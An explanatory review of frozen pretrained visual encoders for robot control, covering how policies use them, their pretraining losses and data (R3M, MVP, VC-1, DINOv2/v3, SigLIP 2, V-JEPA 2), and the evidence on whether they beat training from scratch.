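# Frozen pretrained visual encoders for robot control: how they are used, what data and training they need, and whether they beat training from scratch

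## What a frozen visual encoder is and how a robot uses one

A visual encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. It is frozen if its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, stay fixed while the robot learns a task. Researchers first train the encoder on a large collection of photographs or video, most of which shows no robots. They then attach a second network, which learns to choose the robot's actions from the features. R3M (2022) and VC-1 (2023) are the best-known encoders built for robots, but general-purpose vision networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 are often used too.

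Researchers use frozen pretrained encoders because they have few examples from which to train a robot. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, from which the robot's policy must work out perhaps eight numbers to control an arm. In *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tested the VC-1 encoder on a real Franka arm. Their policy took in one camera image, seven joint angles and the width of the gripper, and output target values for the joint angles and gripper width. They had between 30 and 250 demonstrations for each task, each a recording of a successful run in which a person steered the arm by remote control. Fifty recordings of a bottle on a table are a poor basis for learning to interpret images. The hope is that a pretrained encoder already extracts the visual information the policy needs, so that the policy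 only has to learn the movement from the demonstrations.

In one line:

**action = head(encoder(image), joint readings)**

The policy is the whole mapping from observation to action. The control head is the part of the policy that turns features, and often joint readings, into actions. *R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) used a head with two layers of 256 units and appended the joint readings to the encoder's output. *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control* (Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) left out the joint readings, so its policies had to get all their information from the images.

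Heads are usually much smaller than the encoder, but this is no longer a safe assumption. In one policy in *JEPA Dots* (2026), the frozen encoder accounts for 86.8 million of 92.4 million parameters, so training updates about 6% of the network. *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared twenty encoders using heads of 139 to 156 million parameters, and thirteen of the encoders were smaller than their heads.

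### How the policy learns

Most work on frozen encoders uses behaviour cloning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents as ordinary supervised regression: collect expert demonstrations, then fit a network that reproduces the expert's actions. For an image *I*, joint readings *p* and a demonstrated action *a*, the usual loss is the squared error:

**loss = ‖a − head(encoder(I), p)‖²**

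Each training update, called a gradient step, averages the loss over a random batch of recorded moments and moves every trainable weight slightly in the direction that would lower that average. An epoch is one pass through all the recorded moments. With 1,250 moments and batches of 256, an epoch takes five gradient steps.

Many control heads from 2026 predict a short sequence of future actions by flow matching, in which the head starts from random noise and learns the direction that leads to the demonstrated actions. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow-matching loss, which is still a squared error, but on the direction.

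A policy with a low loss can still fail when it controls a robot. A small mistake can take a cloned policy to a position the demonstrator never visited, where it makes a larger mistake. This problem is called covariate shift. Researchers therefore run the policy many times and measure its success rate, which is the share of these attempts, or rollouts, that reach the goal.

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error instead of from an expert. It receives a reward from the environment after it acts, and training increases the expected sum of these rewards, with later ones shrunk by a factor γ. *LeRobot* (2026) writes this as E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where *r* is the reward. Data is measured in environment steps, each of which is one action taken in a simulator or on a robot. Policies need a great many steps, so, as *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) notes, they are commonly trained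 in simulation before being tested on a real robot.

### Which weights training changes

Four set-ups recur in the literature. They differ in where the encoder's weights come from and in whether the robot task may change them.

| Set-up | Encoder's weights at the start | What training on the task changes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen pretrained | Learned from images or video | Control head |
| Fine-tuned | Learned from images or video | Encoder and control head |
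| From scratch | Random | Encoder and control head |
| Random frozen | Random | Control head |

A random frozen encoder is a control experiment, not something anyone would choose for a working robot. It shows how well the head can do with untrained features and its other inputs, which is sometimes surprisingly well. On two tasks with a three-fingered robot, Majumdar and colleagues' random frozen encoder scored 57.8, slightly above the 56.1 of a network trained from scratch. The policy also received the fingertip positions, and the score gave credit for partial progress, so it could probably have earned much of its score without useful vision.

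Freezing an encoder can speed up training regardless of how good its features are. A frozen encoder gives the same output for the same image every time, so a researcher can run it once over all the demonstrations and store the results. On one set of tasks, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, measured 0.003 seconds per training iteration with stored features, against 0.263 seconds for an encoder learning from scratch. The finished policy was slower with a pretrained encoder (2.66 seconds per episode against 1.61), because the pretrained encoders were larger than the from-scratch network. Much of the training speedup disappears in reinforcement learning, where every environment step produces a new image to encode.

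### Pooled features and patch features

Encoders come in two main designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image to build a grid of feature vectors, which gets coarser from layer to layer. Most encoders of this kind, including R3M, are ResNets. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, the final grid of the ResNet that Chen and colleagues tested is seven by seven, or 49 vectors. A vision transformer (ViT), the design behind VC-1, cuts the image into square patches, gives each patch a vector, and combines information across the vectors over many layers. An image of the same size yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Many transformers also have an extra vector, the class token, which collects a summary of the scene.

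A pooled feature is one vector for the whole image, either the class token or the average over the patch grid. Patch features keep a separate vector for each patch, so the head can use information about what is where in the image. A mid-sized ViT with 768 numbers per patch outputs 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, as many as the input image contains, and pooling reduces them to 768.

The early robot papers mostly used pooled features, which now seems to hurt performance on fine manipulation. Liang and colleagues trained policies for twelve simulated kitchen tasks on a humanoid robot. When they replaced each camera view's patch features with their average and retrained the same head, success with a frozen DINOv2 fell from 32.3% to 9.9%. The size of the drop depends on the task. In *Patch Policy* (2026), a policy on frozen features placed an average of 1.73 cubes with patch features and 0.21 with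 pooled ones, but on a set of LIBERO tasks both scored 98 to 99%.

### The test suites

The same few simulated suites turn up in paper after paper:

- **Adroit** has a 28-joint humanlike hand; papers on frozen encoders mostly use its two hardest tasks, turning a pen to a given orientation and carrying a ball to a target.
- **MetaWorld** has a Sawyer arm at a table, with tasks such as pressing a button, opening a drawer or fitting a ring onto a peg.
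- **Franka Kitchen** has a Franka arm that opens doors and a microwave and turns knobs in a kitchen, which Nair and colleagues moved around between episodes and Parisi and colleagues kept still, so their scores are not comparable.
- **DeepMind Control** has simple simulated bodies that walk, run, reach or spin an object, and papers usually report return on it instead of success.
- **Habitat** puts an agent inside realistic indoor scenes and asks it to find the spot shown in a photograph (image navigation) or an object of a named type.
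- **LIBERO**, from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, has 130 arm tasks with written instructions and 50 human demonstrations each; Chen and colleagues, among others, report on four groups of ten tasks.

Success rates from three of these suites show how little one can assume about the order of the four set-ups.

| Set-up | MetaWorld, cloning (Majumdar and colleagues) | Image navigation, reinforcement learning (Majumdar and colleagues) | LIBERO, cloning (Chen and colleagues) |
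|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen pretrained | 88.8% | 70.3% | 77.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 22.7% | 81.6% | 97.0% |
| From scratch | 49.9% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Random frozen | 0.5% | 45.2% | not tested |

The pretrained encoder is VC-1 in the 2023 results and a small DINOv2 in the 2026 results. The 2023 network trained from scratch was also a smaller ViT than VC-1, so the columns don't isolate a single variable. Still, fine-tuning did worse than training from scratch in one column and best in the other two. Majumdar and colleagues suspected overfitting on MetaWorld, where they had 25 demonstrations per task to fine-tune a network of 307 million parameters.

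### Three budgets

People often say that a robot with a frozen encoder "needs little data", which can refer to any of three quantities that vary almost independently.

An encoder learns from pretraining data before it is used for any robot task. R3M was trained for a million gradient steps on a collection of more than 3,500 hours of video of people going about daily life, and VC-1 was trained on 5.6 million images. The policy then learns the robot task from task data, which was 5 to 100 demonstrations in Nair and colleagues' simulations and 20 per task, under ten minutes of recording, on their real robot. The claim that frozen encoders need little data refers to task data. Someone who downloads an encoder cares mainly about the amount of task data, because the pretraining is already done and many tasks can share it. That amount matters less to someone asking which method learns more from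 each image.

Differences in gradient steps are easy to overlook because papers state them in different units. On Franka Kitchen, with 25 demonstrations of 50 frames each (1,250 frames in all), Parisi and colleagues trained for 100 epochs in batches of 256, or about 500 gradient steps. Nair and colleagues trained on the same number of frames for 20,000 steps in batches of 32. Their policy therefore received about forty times as many updates and processed about five times as many examples, counting repeats.

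In reinforcement learning, the number of gradient steps is even less closely tied to the amount of task data. For image navigation, Majumdar and colleagues used 500 million environment steps, and their settings imply roughly 100,000 gradient steps. Nair and colleagues' smallest kitchen dataset had 250 frames, and they trained on it for 20,000 gradient steps. Majumdar and colleagues used two million times as much task data but only about five times as many gradient steps.

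Comparisons of training budgets also depend on whether the budget is set per policy or per task. Liang and colleagues gave every policy 100,000 gradient steps, whether it learned one task or twelve. Twelve separate policies therefore used twelve times as many updates as one shared policy, which kept 87.7% of their success. Training can still take a lot of compute when the encoder is frozen. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuo-motor Control* (2026), the encoder is frozen and each task has at most 200 demonstrations, but the policy on top is a network the size of a language model, trained from random weights. Training takes 12 to 15 hours per task on 32 H100 processors.

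### The dispute over training from scratch

The papers that made frozen encoders popular reported large gains. Parisi and colleagues found that every pretrained encoder they tried beat training from scratch in all four domains they tested. Nair and colleagues reported that R3M had a success rate of about 62% over twelve tasks, more than 20 percentage points above a network trained from scratch.

Hansen and colleagues replied that the from-scratch baseline had been weak. They kept the earlier experimental set-ups and changed only how the small convolutional network was trained, shifting each image slightly at random. This is standard in reinforcement learning, but few people used it for behavior cloning. The network's success rate on Adroit rose from 19.4% to 63.1%. On the same tasks, frozen R3M reached 64.0%, and two other frozen encoders reached 52.9% and 44.0%. They acknowledged that frozen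 encoders did slightly better with only ten demonstrations and made training much faster. They also suspected that the test suites were too visually simple for a pretrained encoder to give an advantage.

Evidence from 2026 has not settled whether frozen encoders beat training from scratch. Chen and colleagues' frozen encoder scored 77.2%, about level with the 78.1% of the same network trained from scratch, though with only one training seed. *Patch Policy* reports a larger difference, in favor of the frozen encoder, on a real robot. A policy using frozen DINOv2 patch features fully inserted a power cable in 70% of 20 trials, compared with 35% for ACT, a well-known policy whose vision network starts from random weights. This is not a matched comparison, in which both sides have the same stated budget and differ only in the encoder, because the two policies have different control heads. The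 encoder may therefore account for only part of the gap.

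## Choosing an encoder: how R3M, MVP and VC-1 were pretrained

A control head on a frozen encoder can only use the information that pretraining left in the features. If the encoder gives the same output wherever a cup stands on the table, no number of demonstrations will teach the head to find the cup. The choice of encoder should therefore take into account the pretraining loss, the quantity that pretraining minimizes, as well as the images. The early robot encoders used very different losses. PVR was trained to compare altered copies of a photograph, R3M to put video frames in order and match them to captions, and MVP and VC-1 to fill in missing parts of an image.

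### PVR: contrastive learning on photographs

Parisi and colleagues adapted MoCo (momentum contrast), an existing method for learning from unlabelled images, to make its features better suited to control. Their encoder is usually called PVR, for pre-trained visual representation. MoCo makes two altered copies of a photograph by cropping, flipping and shifting the colours. It then trains a network, here a ResNet-50, to give the two copies similar features and other photographs different ones, an approach called contrastive learning. This training also removes information about whatever the alterations change. After enough colour shifts, the network gives a red mug and a brown mug much the same features, which helps it recognise mugs but doesn't help a robot that has to pick up the red one.

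Parisi and colleagues retrained MoCo with crops alone and with colour changes alone to see which image alterations suit control. Crops alone gave the best average over their four test domains, while colour changes alone did clearly worse in every domain except DeepMind Control. They guess that cropping makes the network encode where objects are relative to the robot instead of where they fall in the frame, but they didn't test this.

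They also tested which layer the features should come from. The usual choice is the ResNet's last layer (they call it the fifth), whose features mostly describe what kind of thing is in the picture. Features from the third layer worked better for the hand, the kitchen arm and the simple walking bodies, while those from the fifth worked better for navigation. Their final encoder uses layers three, four and five together. Because the earlier layers output many more numbers than the last one, they added a small block to compress each of them to the size of the last layer's output, and trained that block on the original MoCo task.

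The paper is best known for showing that policies trained on the fused features did about as well as policies trained on true state information in all four domains, and better in Franka Kitchen. A simulator can supply this information, such as the exact positions of the robot and the objects, in place of camera images. In Habitat, for example, it is a list of twelve numbers with the agent's position and orientation, the target's position and the identity of the scene. Before the changes to crops and layers, no standard encoder had matched the performance of true state information on the hand, kitchen and walking tasks.

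This does not mean that the features contain the full state. Parisi and colleagues used the simulators' default lists of state variables, and they note that the same information can be easier or harder to learn from depending on how it is represented. They also chose the crops and layers by success on the same four domains used for the final result, which probably inflates that result somewhat. Still, ImageNet has only 1.2 million photographs, none of them from the test environments, and pretraining took one to three days on eight GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards, or about 190 to 580 GPU-hours, which is feasible for a university lab.

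### R3M: time, language and sparsity

Nair and colleagues wanted features that follow an action as it unfolds, whereas MoCo treats every photograph separately. They therefore trained R3M on Ego4D, a collection of first-person video in which each short clip comes with a sentence describing what the person does. From each clip they draw five frames: one from the first fifth, one from the last fifth, and three in order in between.

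The first part of the loss is time-contrastive. Take three frames of one clip in order, *i*, *j* and *k*, plus a frame from another video. Write *z* for the encoder's output on a frame, *z′* for its output on the frame from the other video, and *S* for similarity, which is minus the distance between two outputs. Then:

**time loss = −log [ exp S(zᵢ, zⱼ) / ( exp S(zᵢ, zⱼ) + exp S(zᵢ, zₖ) + exp S(zᵢ, z′) ) ]**

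The loss is small when frame *i* is closer to *j* than to *k* or the frame from the other video. If those three distances are 1, 3 and 5, the fraction is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. Swapping the first two distances, so that the later frame *k* is closer than *j*, raises the loss to 2.14. If all three distances are equal, the loss is 1.10. In practice, Nair and colleagues use three frames from other videos instead of one.

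This loss rewards features that change steadily as the action goes on. The position of a hand or a moving pan helps to tell *j* from *k*, while the kitchen wall behind the person doesn't, because it appears in both. But the wall does help to tell one video from another, so the loss doesn't remove backgrounds altogether. The camera also moves with the person, so some of the change that the features track is probably camera movement.

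The second part ties the features to the sentence. A small additional network, *G*, takes the features of the first frame, the features of a later frame and the sentence *l*, and outputs a score for how far the change between the two frames completes the description:

**language loss = −log [ exp G(z₀, zⱼ, l) / ( exp G(z₀, zⱼ, l) + exp G(z₀, zᵢ, l) + exp G(z′₀, z′ⱼ, l) ) ]**

For "putting the apple on the plate", the score should be higher late in the clip than early, and higher for this clip than for one of somebody folding a towel. To produce such scores, the encoder has to represent the apple, the plate and their positions relative to each other. Training does less to make it represent things that people don't mention. Nair and colleagues use *G* only during pretraining, and the robot's policy uses only the encoder.

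The last part consists of two penalties on the size of the features:

**total loss = time loss + language loss + 0.00001 ‖z‖₁ + 0.00001 ‖z‖₂**

The first penalty, ‖z‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *z*. It makes *z* sparse, meaning that many entries are pushed to zero and only a few features are active for any one image. The second, ‖z‖₂, is the length of the vector and keeps the values small overall. The aim is to reduce covariate shift, because a situation can differ from the demonstrations in fewer ways when fewer features are active.

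Nair and colleagues then ran an ablation, removing parts of the pretraining recipe one at a time and training policies on each resulting encoder. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Version | Franka Kitchen | MetaWorld | Adroit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full R3M | 53.1 | 69.2 | 65.0 | 62.4 |
| Without random crops | 51.1 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 60.4 |
| Without the ‖z‖₁ penalty | 46.7 | 65.0 | 66.5 | 59.4 |
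| Without the language loss | 47.2 | 67.0 | 45.6 | 53.2 |

Removing language causes the largest drop, 9.2 points on average. But about 70% of that drop comes from Adroit, which supplies only two of the twelve tasks and counts for a third of the average. Weighting each task equally reduces the drop to about 6.6 points. The averages have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the two-point effect of the crops could easily be noise, and the three-point effect of the sparsity penalty is not much more certain. Removing that penalty slightly improved results on Adroit. Nair and colleagues suspect this is because the Adroit policies had more demonstrations and so drifted less.

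The R3M paper concludes that all the components are important, but its ablation has no version without the time-contrastive loss, so the contribution of that loss is unknown. The language loss also trains the model to rank late frames above early ones, so an R3M without the time-contrastive loss would still learn something about frame order. For the same reason, the version without the language loss lost some training on frame order as well as the training on language.

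### Masked autoencoding: MVP and VC-1

MVP and VC-1 use neither time nor text. Both rely on masked autoencoding, a method that He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, developed for ordinary image recognition. It works as follows for an image of 224 by 224 pixels:

1. Cut the image into 196 patches and hide 147 of them (75%), chosen at random.
2. Run the encoder, a vision transformer, on the 49 visible patches only.
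3. Put a shared placeholder vector in each of the 147 gaps and pass the full set to a second, much smaller transformer, the decoder.
4. Have the decoder predict the pixels of the hidden patches, and take the squared error on those patches as the loss.
5. After training, throw the decoder away and run the encoder on whole images.

Most of the patches have to be hidden because images are repetitive. If only a few are missing, the network can fill them in by continuing the surrounding colours and edges, and it learns little about objects. Running the encoder on only the visible quarter of the patches also saves computation. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a large model in 15.4 hours on 128 TPU cores (Google's AI chips), compared with 42.4 hours when the encoder also processed the placeholders.

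To reconstruct a hidden patch, the network must predict what was there, in what colour and exactly where. Masked autoencoding therefore never rewards an encoder for discarding position or colour, as contrastive learning can. Keeping this information seems useful for robot control, but the loss does not prioritise the parts of an image that matter to the task, so a patch of blank wall counts as much as one containing a drawer handle.

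Keeping these encoders frozen may also limit their performance. Kaiming He and colleagues tested a large model on ImageNet and found that it classified 84.9% of images correctly when fine-tuned, but 73.5% when frozen with only a linear classifier on top. The network evidently held useful information in a form that a linear classifier could not fully use. When they pretrained with a decoder of one layer instead of eight, frozen accuracy fell to 65.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that with a shallow decoder, the encoder's last layers have to do part of the work of reconstructing the image, which makes their output less useful for other tasks. It is unclear whether this carries over to robots, because classification depends on an object's category while a robot mostly needs its position, and a control head with a few layers can extract more than a linear classifier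 can.

Xiao, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022) applied the method to robots in *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control* (MVP). They collected about 700,000 images of people handling objects, from first-person kitchen video (Epic Kitchens), YouTube clips (100 Days of Hands) and short crowd-sourced recordings (Something-Something). They trained a small vision transformer on these images for 1,600 epochs using 16 GPUs, then froze it and trained the policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. Freezing, they argued, keeps the encoder from overfitting to one task and greatly reduces the memory and time needed to train the policy, because no gradients have to pass through the encoder.

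The same group trained a much larger second version in *Real-World Robot Learning with Masked Visual Pre-training* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2022). They added 2.6 million frames from Ego4D and the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet to the original 700,000 images, for a total of 4.5 million, and trained encoders of 22, 86 and 307 million parameters. With only the original images, going from 22 to 86 million parameters gave no improvement on their robot and even did some harm. With the larger collection, bigger encoders did better. They concluded that model and data have to grow together.

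VC-1 is close to a repeat of this recipe with broader data, and Majumdar and colleagues say plainly that their paper contains no new technique. They trained encoders of two sizes, 86 and 307 million parameters, on five overlapping collections, which makes ten models. VC-1 is the larger size trained on everything:

| Source | Content | Frames |
|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | First-person daily life | 2,790,520 |
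| Epic Kitchens | First-person cooking | 332,757 |
| Something-Something | Short object manipulations | 315,115 |
| 100 Days of Hands | Hands at work, from YouTube | 99,899 |
| OpenHouse24 | Walks through homes | 499,442 |
| RealEstate10K | Indoor property video | 303,087 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals | 1,281,167 |
| Total | | 5,621,987 |

The two collections of indoor video are the main addition compared with MVP. Majumdar and colleagues included them because they wanted one encoder for both navigation and manipulation. They chose VC-1 from the ten encoders because it had the best average rank across their seven benchmarks, though it was not the best on every one.

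VC-1 was trained on separate still images, though descriptions of it often mention the "over 4,000 hours of video" in its source material. Ego4D, one of its sources, has about 419 million frames, of which training used one in 150. The loss does not relate a frame to the ones before or after it, so anything VC-1 encodes about motion was learned from single images. R3M, which was trained on part of the same Ego4D video, did learn from the order of frames.

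MVP's policies use the encoder's class token as their image feature. Majumdar and colleagues did the same with VC-1 on the table-top, hand and walking tasks, but used the patch features for navigation and mobile manipulation. Masked autoencoding sets no target for the class token in either encoder. The loss covers only patches, so the token learns only what helps reconstruct them.

### What the pretraining cost

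The simplest way to compare how long the encoders trained is to count image presentations, the number of times an image passes through the network during training, including repeats. R3M's batches held 16 clips of 5 frames, so a million steps make 80 million presentations. Nair and colleagues trained the models they released for 1.5 million steps, or 120 million presentations. VC-1 went through its 5.62 million frames 182 times, or about 1.02 billion presentations.

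| Encoder | Different images | Passes through them | Presentations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M, in the paper's experiments | about 5 million | about 16 | 80 million | 23 million |
| R3M, as released | about 5 million | about 24 | 120 million | 23 million |
| MVP, first version | 0.7 million | 1,600 | 1.1 billion | 22 million |
| MVP, larger version | 4.5 million | 400 | 1.8 billion | 22 to 307 million |
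| VC-1 | 5.6 million | 182 | 1.02 billion | 307 million |

The 182 passes come to 1.02 billion image presentations, the same total as 800 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. Majumdar and colleagues gave all ten models the number of updates used for masked autoencoding on ImageNet, so each frame in a larger collection was used less often and training was no longer. VC-1 therefore had only a little over half as many presentations as the larger MVP, although it had more images.

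By this count, VC-1 had about thirteen times as much pretraining as the R3M in the paper. It also used more computation per presentation. Its encoder processes only a quarter of each image during pretraining, but according to Radosavovic and colleagues, a transformer of its size needs about fifteen times as much arithmetic per full image as a ResNet-50. Allowing for both, and for the decoder, VC-1's pretraining took very roughly 40 to 70 times as much computation as R3M's, depending on the version of R3M.

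Majumdar and colleagues report over 10,000 GPU-hours for the whole family of models that includes VC-1. A run by He and colleagues gives a rough estimate of VC-1's share. It used the same encoder size and number of image presentations, and took 15.4 hours on 128 cores, or about 2,000 core-hours. Because the chips were different, this estimate is only good to an order of magnitude.

### The general-purpose encoders now used instead

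*Patch Policy* (2026) compared five frozen encoders for robot control, none of them built for robots. DINOv2 has the longest track record of the five. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) built its training set from 1.2 billion web images, keeping the 142 million that resembled images in curated collections such as ImageNet and Google Landmarks.

Their training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. For each image, both networks produce a set of probabilities, and the loss pushes the student's (*pₛ*) towards the teacher's (*pₜ*):

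**loss = −Σ pₜ log pₛ**

DINOv2 applies this loss at two levels. At the image level, the student and teacher process different crops of the same photograph, and the loss rewards matching class tokens. This favors a summary of the image that stays the same when the framing changes. At the patch level, some patches are hidden from the student, which is trained to match the teacher's output for each one. This resembles masked autoencoding, except that the target is the teacher's representation of the patch instead of its pixels.

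In an ablation, removing DINOv2's patch-level loss lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 85.8% to 85.3%, but lowered a standard score for labelling each region of an image (segmentation) from 47.1 to 44.2. The patch-level loss is thus the one that matters most for a robot policy using patch features. DINOv2's features also need less processing than those of a masked autoencoder. When Oquab and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by finding the most similar training images, their largest model was right 83.5% of the time and the largest masked autoencoder 49.4%.

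That largest model has 1.1 billion parameters, which is large to run on a robot. Most people use a smaller version that Oquab and colleagues made by distillation, which means training a small network to reproduce the output of a large one. At one size, they also trained a small network without distillation, and the distilled network did better on all 12 of their benchmarks.

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled this up. They selected 1.7 billion images from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram images, added some standard image collections, and trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters. The main phase ran for a million steps with 4,096 images per batch, or 4.1 billion image presentations. That is four times as many as VC-1 had, in a network more than twenty times the size. They again distilled smaller versions for general use.

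Long training turned out to damage the patch features. Classification kept improving, but after about 200,000 steps segmentation got worse, because the patch vectors drifted towards the class token and told less and less about their own spot in the image. The remedy is called Gram anchoring. Let *X* be the table of patch vectors for one image, each scaled to length one. Then *XXᵀ* lists how similar every patch is to every other patch. An extra loss holds the student's list (*S*) close to that of an earlier checkpoint (*G*), saved before the damage:

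**Gram loss = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²**

The vectors themselves can still change. For example, if they all rotate together, their similarities stay the same, and so does the loss. Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after the first million steps, and segmentation performance recovered within 10,000 more.

However, better segmentation does not guarantee that patch features provide everything a robot might need. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) separates two properties: whether a patch's appearance can be recovered from its features, and whether the same point gets matching features in two views. Gram anchoring compares patches within a single view, so it enforces neither property directly. In the paper's experiments, anchoring a mid-sized model to a checkpoint from the original DINO greatly improved matching across views but did little to improve appearance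 recovery. In a large model, it improved appearance recovery in the deeper layers but did not consistently improve matching. In *Patch Policy*'s robot tests, DINOv3 did no better than DINOv2 on most tasks.

SigLIP 2, like CLIP, learns from captions. It is trained to predict whether each image and each caption in a batch belong together. Siméoni and colleagues say it was trained on more than 40 billion image–text pairs, a hundred times CLIP's 400 million. Captions teach a model what things are but can leave out details such as their exact position. "A mug on a table", for example, is true wherever on the table the mug stands. Oquab and colleagues give this loss of detail as a reason for training without text. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, changed the training recipe partly to address this problem, and report large improvements over the first SigLIP in locating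 objects and in patch-level tasks.

*Patch Policy* still found SigLIP 2 weaker than the other encoders overall, and suggests that it loses geometric detail because it is trained to match images to language. The paper's results only partly fit that explanation. SigLIP 2 came last on pushing a T-shaped block into place and on the LIBERO tasks, but it scored slightly higher than DINOv3 on both tasks that involve placing two blocks, where position should matter just as much.

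V-JEPA 2 is the only one of these encoders pretrained to process video clips instead of single images. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the network predicts the features, not the pixels, of regions hidden in space and time. It can therefore ignore unpredictable detail, such as the exact flicker of leaves, and keep what follows from the motion so far. It was pretrained on over a million hours of internet video, hundreds of times the length of VC-1's sources. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) also describes a version trained further on 62 hours of robot video. This version predicts the results of a robot's actions and can plan with those predictions.

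*Theia* (2024) distils several existing vision models into one compact encoder for robots, which approximates the features of all of them and keeps those features spatial instead of pooling them. It beat earlier robot encoders, including VC-1 and its contemporaries, on Majumdar and colleagues' own benchmark tasks. Distillation may take little compute, but a fair comparison of pretraining budgets would also have to include what was used to train the teacher models.

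These encoders aren't interchangeable parts, even once the choice of objective is settled. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the versions that *Patch Policy* tested give the control head quite different inputs:

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Patches | Numbers per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 142 million selected images | 16 × 16 | 384 |
| DINOv3, small | 1.7 billion selected images, plus standard collections | 14 × 14 | 384 |
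| WebSSL | Unselected web images | 16 × 16 | 1,024 |
| SigLIP 2 | Over 40 billion image–text pairs | 14 × 14 | 768 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours of video | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |

*Patch Policy* got its best results with DINOv2 and WebSSL, which applies the DINO loss to web images without the selection step, and recommends these two for robot work. But the WebSSL network it tested is many times larger than its DINOv2 and outputs nearly three times as many numbers per patch. The small DINOv2 also has a finer grid than the small DINOv3, with 256 patches against 196. The ranking is useful for choosing which of these models to download, but it is weaker evidence about which objective is best, since the models differ in size, grid and data as well as loss.

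## Telling whether the pretraining data or the pretraining method helps

Nair and colleagues trained a Franka arm on five household jobs in a student's apartment, using 20 demonstrations per job. The arm succeeded in 56% of trials with frozen R3M features and 24% with frozen CLIP features. Each job had only ten trials, but the CLIP policy never succeeded at folding a towel or putting lettuce in a pan. This is a decent reason to try R3M before CLIP on a similar robot, but it doesn't explain the difference, because the two encoders differ in both their pretraining images and their loss. Finding out which of these mattered, as someone building a better encoder would need to, requires a comparison that keeps either the images or the loss the same.

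### The same images with a different loss

Nair and colleagues ran one such control by training MoCo, the contrastive method behind PVR, on exactly the Ego4D frames that R3M used, with the same type of network and amount of computation. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard errors in brackets where the paper reports them.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Franka Kitchen | Adroit |
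|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | ImageNet | 34 | not stated |
| MoCo | Ego4D | 42.0 (2.8) | 54.9 (2.7) |
| R3M | Ego4D | 53.1 (2.7) | 65.0 (1.7) |
| R3M without the language loss | Ego4D | 47.2 (2.9) | 45.6 (3.3) |

On Franka Kitchen, pretraining on Ego4D instead of ImageNet adds 8 points, and using R3M's loss instead of MoCo's adds another 11. Nair and colleagues conclude that the data and the loss both help. The gaps of 11 and 10 points between R3M and MoCo, both pretrained on Ego4D, are about three times their combined standard errors, so they are probably not noise in the policy training.

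But R3M and MoCo shared only the video frames, and R3M also trained on the clips' human-written captions. It is fairer to compare MoCo with the version of R3M trained without the language loss, which scores 5 points higher than MoCo in the kitchen, a difference within the noise, and 9 points lower on Adroit. Nair and colleagues point out that R3M without language still beats PVR and CLIP, but those encoders learned from other images. On the same frames and without captions, there is little sign that R3M's training method is better than MoCo's. The captions, or the combination of captions and frame order, seem to account for most of R3M's advantage.

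The 8-point gain attributed to the data is also a bit uncertain. The only ImageNet-trained MoCo the paper describes is PVR, which combines features from three layers, and it doesn't mention doing this for the Ego4D version. Some of the gain may come from using different layers or from having about four times as many images.

In the same experiment, MVP scored 27.0% in the kitchen and 51.4% on Adroit. MVP is a vision transformer and the others are ResNets, so its result can't be attributed to masked autoencoding alone.

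The benchmark of Majumdar and colleagues contains another comparison on the same source of images, though they don't present it as one. They tested both R3M and VIP, a ResNet-50 that also learned from about 5 million Ego4D frames, but with a loss that trains the features to reflect progress towards a goal. R3M did better on five of the seven benchmarks, including Adroit (73.3% against 54.0%) and picking up objects with a mobile robot (33.2% against 7.2%). VIP did better on the two navigation benchmarks, including image navigation (48.8% against 30.6%). So the loss can matter a great deal, but which loss is better depends on the task.

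### The same loss with different images

Majumdar and colleagues trained all ten of their encoders with the same loss, so comparing them shows the effect of the training images and of network size. The table gives their average scores over the seven benchmarks.

| Pretraining images | Frames | 86 million parameters | 307 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 2.8 million | 62.2 | 63.5 |
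| Ego4D + manipulation | 3.5 million | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| Ego4D + navigation | 3.6 million | 63.8 | 67.1 |
| Ego4D + both | 4.3 million | 64.1 | 67.2 |
| Ego4D + both + ImageNet (VC-1 at the larger size) | 5.6 million | 66.2 | 68.7 |

The added manipulation and navigation datasets are about the same size, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of content. With the larger network, navigation video adds 3.6 points and manipulation video adds 0.9. Majumdar and colleagues take this as evidence that diversity matters more than size, since Ego4D already contains a lot of video of people handling objects.

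Adding navigation video seems to have helped mainly with navigation. With the larger network, it raised the object navigation score from 47.6% to 57.4% and the image navigation score from 55.8% to 70.5%. Those two increases account for 98% of the 3.6-point rise in the average across the seven benchmarks. Even the navigation gain may be overstated. The 55.8% looks like an unlucky run, because the smaller network, trained on the same frames, scored 64.0% on image navigation. If the larger network had matched that score, the rise in the average would have been about a third smaller.

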